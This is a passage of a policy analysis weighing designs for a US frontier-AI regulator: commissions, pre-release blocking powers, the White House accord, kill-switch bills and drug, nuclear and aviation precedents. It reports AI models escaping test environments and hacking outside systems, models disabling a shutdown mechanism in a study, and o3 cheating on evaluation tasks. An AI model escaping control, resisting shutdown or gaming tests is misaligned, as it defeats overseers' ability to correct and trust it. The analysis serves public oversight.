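The 9/11 Commission is the strongest example in favor of an inquiry. Its ten members agreed unanimously on 41 recommendations, and Congress passed the first major law based on them within five months. But the commission started slowly. Its first chair, Henry Kissinger, resigned within weeks rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients, and the members first met two months after the commission was created. They later needed two months beyond their original deadline.

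The government also made little or no progress at first on many of the commission's recommendations. In December 2005 the former members graded its progress on all 41 and gave 17 of them a D or an F. Congress was especially reluctant to reform itself. Legislators never agreed to the commission's proposal that a single committee, or one in each chamber, control both the powers and the budgets of the intelligence agencies. A plan to concentrate AI policy in one committee could meet the same resistance.

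Baird considers six months a realistic deadline because an earlier national security task force worked that quickly. The Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened the task force in April 2002. Within six months it had a blueprint for sharing information between intelligence agencies, and some agencies began to follow it. But the task force was private and needed no statute or political appointments. Its ideas became law only after the official commission had taken them up over the next 20 months.

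Baird's other example is only partly encouraging, because the commission identified a danger early but the government did not change enough to meet it. After the Cold War, a congressional commission led by Les Aspin and then Harold Brown proposed in its 1996 report that the intelligence agencies turn toward new threats such as terrorism. Five years later, the agencies still failed to share information that might have exposed the September 11 plot.

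The National Security Commission on AI is a closer comparison because it dealt with a fast-moving technology and had no recent catastrophe to investigate. Congress created it in August 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The law gave it 180 days to deliver a first report, but the members did not hold their first full meeting until March 2019 and delivered the report at the end of July, almost a year after the law passed. The final report followed in March 2021, 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

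Congress accepted some of the commission's advice while it was still working. The defense act for 2021 created a Pentagon steering committee on new technology and a task force to plan shared computing for AI researchers. Congress did not similarly enact the commission's larger proposals, such as creating an academy to train technologists for government and raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission concentrated on defense and competition with China and did not propose a regulator for AI companies, so its record is weak evidence of whether Congress would follow advice to create one.

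The two efforts inside Congress were faster but had less effect. Schumer announced the Senate forums in June 2023, and he and three colleagues published a plan based on them in May 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that holding much of this work in private was a "consequential mistake." Their criticism applies to commissions too, since a plan made in private may not persuade people who took no part in it. The 9/11 Commission, by contrast, heard 160 witnesses in public.

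Lieu, who co-chaired the House task force, said in July 2026 that he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with guardrails on AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). His statement overlooks the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But Lieu is right about frontier models, for which Congress had set no safety rules eighteen months after the task force's bipartisan report.

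### Delay and interim rules

The main objection to a commission is that AI would change while its members deliberated. Schumer made the point himself when he announced the forums: "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new" (Good Morning America, 2023). In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

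Baird hoped the commission would be finished by spring, but that required Congress to create it in October. If the new Congress passed the law at the end of January 2027, a six-month deadline would fall at the end of July. If the first report were as late as the AI commission's, it would arrive in January 2028. Congress would then have to write a bill, pass it and give an agency time to make rules. If AI companies are as close to automating their research as many of their employees believe, the commission might be describing models that were already out of date.

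Supporters reply that Congress can pass interim rules while it studies permanent ones. Van Hollen wants "enforceable guardrails today while developing a long-term regulatory framework," and Baird's immediate safety reviews follow the same plan. But making these reviews compulsory would require a statute, so Congress would have to agree on much of the most disputed question before the commission had done anything to produce agreement.

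A narrower interim rule would be easier to pass. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

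The bill also shows what a quick rule can miss. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July incident at OpenAI, which prompted the bill, would probably fall outside it for both reasons.

Even a good interim rule could weaken the commission, because legislators who had passed something might feel less pressure to act on the commission's report. Without an interim rule, they could use the commission as a reason to postpone every other bill. Congress could limit both risks by putting the rule and the inquiry in one statute and setting a date for the rule to expire. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill takes roughly this form, combining a temporary testing program with a required plan for permanent oversight.

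## The case against a new regulator

Opponents of a new regulator disagree about whether Congress should pass binding safety rules at all. President Trump comes closest to wanting none. In September he said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson's position would still allow light rules. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome ones, Solender reports.

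Others want a federal law without a new agency to run it. The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards and not to create a new rule-making body. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies ask the White House to waive federal rules that obstruct their products, for two years at a time.

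Build American AI, an industry-backed group, also wants uniform federal guidelines, mainly because it opposes separate state laws. It presents AI as a source of opportunity for workers and communities. The group grew out of Leading the Future, a political fund whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI would spend at least $10 million on advertisements within months of its launch. As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors.

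The administration's actions have been less consistent than its arguments. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Seventeen months later, he signed the June order on voluntary testing without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the change to models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed.

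### Existing agencies and courts

Fraud, discrimination and negligence are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Americans for Prosperity, the free-market group that Charles and David Koch founded, therefore wants legislators to apply existing law first and write new rules only for proven gaps.

Agencies and courts have applied existing law to AI several times. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's lawsuit, which blamed a chatbot for her son's death, to go forward even though Congress had passed no law on chatbots.

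These cases all involve a product that reached the public and injured identifiable people. A harder test is an unreleased model that escapes its developer's control, gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers. Besides OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

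Several existing laws could apply, but each has a serious gap:

- The federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. If nobody at the developer intended the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone.
- The victim could sue for negligence. But courts in many states do not award purely financial losses in such cases, and if the model escapes without hurting anyone, nobody has a claim.
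- The FTC could act if the company had lied about its safeguards. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind.
- Agencies that regulate cars or medicines have no authority over a model that nobody has put into a car or a medical device.
- California's law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it has a separate category for some kinds of deception by a model.

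The president has stronger powers. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. This supports the opponents' case because the order required no new law or agency. But Trump was able to cancel the requirement on his own, and the government had no such reports when OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026.

Existing law is therefore not enough in this case. Some agencies might punish the company afterwards, but none has a clear duty to inspect its test environment or the power to order repairs before the next escape. This gap is a strong argument for binding rules but a weaker one for a new agency, because Congress could instead make developers pay for any damage their models do outside a test and require them to report escapes to the existing federal cybersecurity agency. Supporters of a regulator would answer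 that somebody with technical knowledge must still decide whether the company has fixed the problem, and that courts are badly placed to do so before anyone is hurt.

### Rules that go out of date

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued since *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that technology changes much faster than law, so rules written in advance tend to address the wrong problem. The EU's AI Act provides some evidence for this. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft focused on particular uses of AI, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the act's duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

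American proposals could have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that some of the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law must come before others. The blueprint's audits and its "procurement gate," which would tie government purchases to safety requirements, both depend on methods that do not yet exist.

The best reply to Thierer is that this argument counts against detailed statutes, and a regulator is one way to avoid them. An agency can change a testing method in months, while Congress may take years to amend a law. In the FRONTIER Act, for example, the requirements for safety frameworks can change by regulation, whereas only Congress could lower the computing threshold, which will become outdated. But agencies can also be slow, and companies may challenge each new rule in court. Thierer's argument is strongest against rules that prescribe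 a particular technical method, and weakest against a duty to report incidents, which would be useful whatever the technology.

### Compliance costs and small companies

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a small one. Vice President JD Vance used this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the government should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics often go further and accuse the leading developers of trying to capture their future regulator.

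Privacy law offers a test of the cost argument. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites when Europe's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and Facebook and Google gained share. Most of the change faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors.

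Supporters reply that legislators can exempt small companies, and the main bills do. Under the FRONTIER Act, yearly audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, an average of about $333 million a year. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would equal about 1.5% of AI spending for a company at that threshold and 0.15% for one that spent ten times as much. The smaller company would still bear a heavier burden, but a cost of 1.5% seems unlikely to determine which companies survive.

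Thresholds may not spare small companies from audits, because customers might start demanding them from every supplier. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warned that an audit process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Some small companies want to influence the rules instead of avoiding them. In September, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for AI small businesses. One of its stated goals is to start work on a federal framework.

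### The race with China

Cruz told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would hold American developers back. Trump made a similar case in a September 2026 online post that Solender quotes. He claimed that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI" and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy."

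The description of China is inaccurate. Since August 2023 its government has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, a form of prior approval that the United States does not have. The Chinese rules mostly concern political content, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would accept delays for safety. But China's example shows that a country can require registration and still produce strong models.

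How much a regulator would slow American companies depends on its powers. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would barely affect the race with China, while a halt to advanced development, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, could affect it a great deal. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against audits.

An agreement with China would make it easier for both countries to be cautious. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned the idea down, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. By November he was more open to it. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, after further talks with Xi, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

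### Why an agency may forbid too much

In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economists Milton and Rose Friedman argued that even well-intentioned regulators can protect their careers by refusing or delaying approval too often. Their example was the Food and Drug Administration. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face public disgrace when patients die. If the official delays a good drug, patients also die, but they and their families may never learn that it could have saved them.

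An AI regulator would have an incentive to be too cautious. Everyone would know to blame it if it approved a model that helped someone attack a power grid, but nobody could identify the patients who lost out if it held back a model that would have sped up the discovery of a cancer treatment. Opponents of AI licensing often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an agency that forbade too much.

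Regulators' incentive to avoid blame by being too cautious is probably the strongest argument against creating a new one, because better staff and more money would not remove it. However, agencies are also sometimes too lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after the second crash, which killed 157 people. Companies' lobbying for approval of their products can outweigh a regulator's fear of blame.

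Congress can also limit the effect of excessive caution by setting deadlines, as the 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office and the FRONTIER Act do. It could also require the agency to estimate what the public would lose from a delay. The argument applies much less to a body that cannot refuse a model, such as one that only collects reports and checks audits.

### The White House accord

Opponents of binding rules can point to an existing voluntary agreement as an alternative. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

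The first commitment covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and says that models should not hack into other systems. The other three commitments provide successive checks on those controls. In early December the companies agreed on dates for carrying out all four, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

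| Commitment | Who does the work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use | The company | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| A team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | The company's employees | Formed by December 31 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | A firm that the company hires | Hired by December 31; no date for finishing an audit |
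| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three | The company's directors | Aim to meet by January 31 |

No government official has to approve the results. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the companies on December 3 to set the dates. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force can question companies and embarrass them, but the accord gives it no power to inspect a model or order a correction.

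The accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Ordinary law might provide a limited remedy. If a company falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, the FTC could sue for deception, and investors in a listed company might sue as well. A company that openly abandoned the accord would probably face neither kind of suit.

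Another weakness, Desai points out, is that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply while one received a far less thorough audit. An audit firm could even help design a company's controls and then assess them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another professional auditor, also asks for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful competitors. Both writers would gain business from strict qualifications, but the gap they describe is real.

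The signers disagree about what the accord is for. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start." According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. In the meantime, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's warning about dominant companies, since six of the largest would be writing the standards for everyone else.

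Earlier voluntary promises had mixed results. Seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 50%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores measure public evidence of compliance more than compliance itself.

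Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest. His argument is supported by a New York Times report from the day of the signing, which, according to Basu, revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord can find a problem, but it still depends on executives or directors to act.

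There is little evidence yet on whether companies are keeping the new promises. It took nine weeks to agree on dates, and the first deadlines have not arrived. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes the companies' commitments but no completed audit. By February, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has named an auditor and whether its board committee has met. They may not learn what the auditor found, because none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish the results.

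## Should the body be able to stop a model before release?

Most bills in Congress would make a developer show the government something before releasing a frontier model. Far fewer would let an official stop the release, which is the most disputed power proposed for a national body. Supporters want someone outside the company to be able to act on a bad test result. Opponents expect officials to be slow or overcautious. The bills also differ on what the government would have to prove to stop a release.

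### One model under the rival schemes

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model on March 1, 2027. It trained the model with 3×10^26 operations. Over the past three years, it has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. In this example, each bill is already law with its rules in place, and the developer has signed the White House accord.

| Scheme | What the company must do by March 1 | Who could stop the release | On what proof |
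|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | Give the NSA access by February 8, and register the model | Nobody | None would be enough |
| Warner's September bill | Give access by January 15, and meet the AI Safety Board's standards | Whoever enforces the standards | Probably a breach of a standard |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a safety framework, undergo IVO reviews, publish a report on the model | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary judgment that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
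| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Take part in Energy Department testing and hand over what it asks for | The department, only if the company does not cooperate | Failure to cooperate, whatever the tests find |
| June order and White House accord | Nothing compulsory; it may submit the model for testing from January 30 | The company's own executives and directors | Whatever they decide |

Suppose that on February 22, government testers find a simple trick that gets the model to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

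Under Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, the NSA would send advice to the company, which could ignore it and release the model on schedule. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." The law firm also notes that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how a company could dispute a result. The minimum fine for refusing access would be $100,000 a day, less than 2% of the invented company's daily revenue of about $5.5 million.

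Warner wrote the September version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Senator Brian Schatz. The extra 24 days might have let the testers find the trick in January, with time for a repair. When they introduced the bill on September 24, Warner said that passage by unanimous consent "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Ted Cruz objected five days later (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

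Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as giving the Energy Department "sweeping AI testing power." The description is right about testing, but a company that had cooperated could release its model the day after reading the department's report on the virus.

The voluntary schemes leave the release decision with the company, which might not know what result would worry the government. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration could also improvise, as it did with export controls in June.

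Of the schemes in the table, only the FRONTIER Act clearly gives an official the power to act on the discovery itself. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on March 1, and it would last until April 15 at the latest. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14. Either order could be narrower than a ban, for example by limiting the model to certain users or requiring a particular safeguard.

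*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act would let the government see a lot but "only act on large events." The text may allow more than that. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that the chance exists now, even if the disaster is years away. A company would argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be near.

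Two other bills would let officials refuse a model without having to prove an emergency. The Sanders–Casar bill would require approval for every release it covers. Under the 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office, a company that wanted to be sure of an answer by March 1, for example, would have had to submit its results by December 1.

### Danger before the release date

The hypothetical model would probably have existed for months before March. Suppose training ended in October and employees have used the model since then to write code and run experiments. Under Warner's July bill, the government might not see it until February 8.

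In OpenAI's July incident, the agent that broke into Hugging Face combined one of the company's GPT models with a model it had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation says companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models."

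A power to block only the release of a model would protect the public from misuse by customers and from the publication of dangerous weights. It would do little to prevent a model from escaping its developer or a thief from copying its weights. A long review could increase the danger inside the company, because a developer that cannot sell a finished model has a strong reason to use it for its own research.

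The FRONTIER Act handles this better than a release gate because IVOs would examine internal use and the Secretary could restrict it through emergency orders. However, an IVO has to report only every six months, so its last regular report on the invented company could date from September, before training ended. It would report sooner only if it noticed the change.

### The Senate draft and its duty of care

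In September 2026 Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating another design. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce a bill within a week. Four days later there was still no public text, so accounts of the terms come from unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks.

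The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their most advanced models. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of their precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

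A duty of care usually matters after an injury, when a court asks whether the defendant was careless. The Senate draft could apply it before a model is released. In January the Secretary might ask the invented company how it had tested the model's knowledge of viruses and what it had done about the results. If the answer was inadequate, the government might block the release without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government would have.

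"Reasonable" is a flexible standard, so it would not go out of date as a computing threshold does. But it could be weak when only a few companies build the most advanced models, because each could defend its practices by pointing to the others'. American courts do not have to accept that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

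The draft may also be narrow. Stan reports that Cruz described the talks as concerning catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That scope would cover the virus but perhaps not an escape. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers.

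### The kill switch bill

The Lieu–Moran bill would make companies keep a working shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call, a company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and the maximum for defying a shutdown order would be ten times that. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules cover.

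The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so the department could not act on the virus problem before March 1, and after that it could act only if the problem met the agency's definition of an emergency. The bill therefore complements a pre-release review but would be a poor substitute for one.

A shutdown order could not stop copies of published weights from running, and the model might interfere with the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments used a simple script that the models could edit, so the results reveal little about a switch that cuts power to a data center. However, they suggest that a company should keep the switch where the model cannot reach it.

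### An agency's order or a judge's

An agency order stops the model first and leaves the company to argue afterwards, while a court order requires the government to persuade a judge before anything stops. The FRONTIER Act uses agency orders, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges," and Anthropic's draft bill would make the government prove its case in court.

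Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last 14 days, so speed is a weaker argument for agencies over courts than it seems. Technical evidence, some of it secret, is a harder problem for courts. A judge would have to decide whether a classified test of a model's knowledge of viruses shows a real danger, probably after hearing experts who disagree. An agency with its own scientists should do this better, but it would also be judging its own decision.

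In 1979 the US government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren issued a temporary order in March and an injunction later that month. The government abandoned the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information. The court acted quickly enough, but its order lost its purpose once the information was available elsewhere. An order against publishing a model's weights would have the same weakness if a foreign developer released an equally capable model.

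Warren's order was also a rare exception to the First Amendment rule against stopping publication in advance. A developer that wanted to publish weights could claim the same protection, and the FRONTIER Act would let it bring that constitutional claim without waiting for a final order. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring an agency to get a judge's approval to stop a model for longer than 14 days. The hypothetical company would then get a hearing by March 15, a month before the FRONTIER Act's provisional order had to end.

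### What the Supreme Court allows

Two rulings from June 2024 limit any federal agency that Congress creates. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, so a court would choose between the two readings of "imminent" and would give the Secretary's preference much less weight than before.

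Judges still defer more to agencies on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would probably defer to the Secretary's estimate of the virus risk if the department had recorded its reasons and evidence. Congress should therefore define the legal test carefully or state plainly that the agency may fill in the details.

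The other ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, concerned a hedge fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial. An AI agency that fined companies in its own hearings would be open to the same challenge, at least where the offense resembled fraud or another traditional claim. Sunstein's commission, which would impose penalties subject to later court review, might need to sue in court instead.

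The FRONTIER Act and Warner's July bill already have the attorney general enforce penalties. But a contested case could take years, and a company might release several more models in that time. *Jarkesy* concerned fines, not orders to stop, so it makes a clear power to issue such orders more valuable to an agency that must act quickly.

### The records of other safety regulators

The best-known success of requiring approval before sale is keeping thalidomide off the US market. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative without better evidence of its safety. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere, while the United States had fewer than 20 recorded cases at the time. Those cases also show the limit of requiring approval, since the American distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for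 supposed trials before the FDA decided.

After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the law had kept out ineffective ones. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Research became less productive in both countries, so regulation could not explain the whole decline, but the fall was steeper in the United States.

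The FDA now aims to decide on a novel drug in about a year, or eight months for a priority drug. Its reviews sped up after 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun, 2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, was 56,000 years of life lost.

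Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA analysts disputed the data. This study and the one discussed above can both be right, because the one above measures the total effect of faster review across all drugs, while this one concerns decisions made under time pressure. Researchers can't observe what a refused drug would have done, so they have to estimate the harm that regulation prevented.

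Nuclear regulation is slower. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in March 2008 and received its licenses in February 2012. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor, but the delays may have caused deaths by keeping safe plants from replacing fossil fuels. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear plants worldwide had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

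The regulator may not be to blame for all of this loss. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants, and that falling productivity on construction sites also contributed.

Aviation appears to have the best record for approval before release. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of airliner. Arnold Barnett's *Aviation Safety* (2020) calculated that the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–17. Better engines, navigation and pilot training contributed along with regulation, and no large country lets uncertified airliners carry passengers, so there is no comparison group. Approval also failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had let Boeing employees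 do much of the certification work, and 346 people died in two crashes.

None of these products is very close to a frontier model:

- A drug waiting for approval is harmless in a warehouse, while a model can cause damage from its developer's own computers. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas companies keep changing their models.
- A reactor is the closest match for danger before sale, since its operator needs permission to build and run it. But engineers understand reactors far better than they understand models, and a four-year review would outlast a model's commercial life.
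- Airliners are the best precedent for correcting products already in use, because the FAA collects incident reports and orders repairs. Few AI companies could wait five years for certification.

The drug studies are the most useful for the AI bills, which rely on short deadlines. They suggest that deadlines and money for reviewers can bring large benefits, but that an agency makes worse decisions when it is running out of time. A bill should therefore specify what happens if testing is unfinished at the deadline. Under Warner's July bill, the model is released anyway. A better rule would allow one short extension if the testers had found a specific warning sign.

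### Whether testers could finish in time

Three weeks is enough for some useful testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about that long with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It caught the model cheating on some tasks but warned that its time and information were limited.

Tests with people take longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work related to making viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how many completed the work. A trial like this would best settle the dispute over the invented model, but it could not be finished in 21 or 45 days. Testers would have to rely on quicker substitutes, such as written questions, which may overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

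CAISI is also short of money and staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers, reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, more than eight times the amount Congress set aside.

A rough calculation shows what a mandatory system would need. Suppose that companies submit 40 models a year and each test takes ten people. With a 21-day period, about 2.3 tests would be under way at any time, requiring 23 testers:

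$40 × 21/365 × 10 ≈ 23$

With 45 days, the number rises to about 49. A body the size of the British institute could manage this on average, but rival companies often release models within days of each other. Testing six at once would take 60 testers, plus the people who design new tests or monitor models already in use.

Warner's July bill avoids part of the problem by using the NSA, which has far more money and many cybersecurity experts. The Energy Department's laboratories have similar strengths in nuclear weapons. Neither is an obvious employer for experts on models that deceive their developers, and CAISI would need a much larger budget to hire them. Without enough testers, an agency with the power to stop a model would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay models only because it had not yet tested them.

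## Can the body stay independent of the president and the AI companies?

An official who can stop a frontier model has great power over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A president could use that power to reward allies and punish critics, and the companies have a strong incentive to seek the official's favor. Some protections against one of these dangers make the other worse.

### The president's power to fire regulators

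For most of the past century, Congress shielded some regulators by limiting the president's power to fire them. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," so a commissioner could defy the president on policy and keep the job. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, known as for-cause protection, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress gave it to dozens of other agencies.

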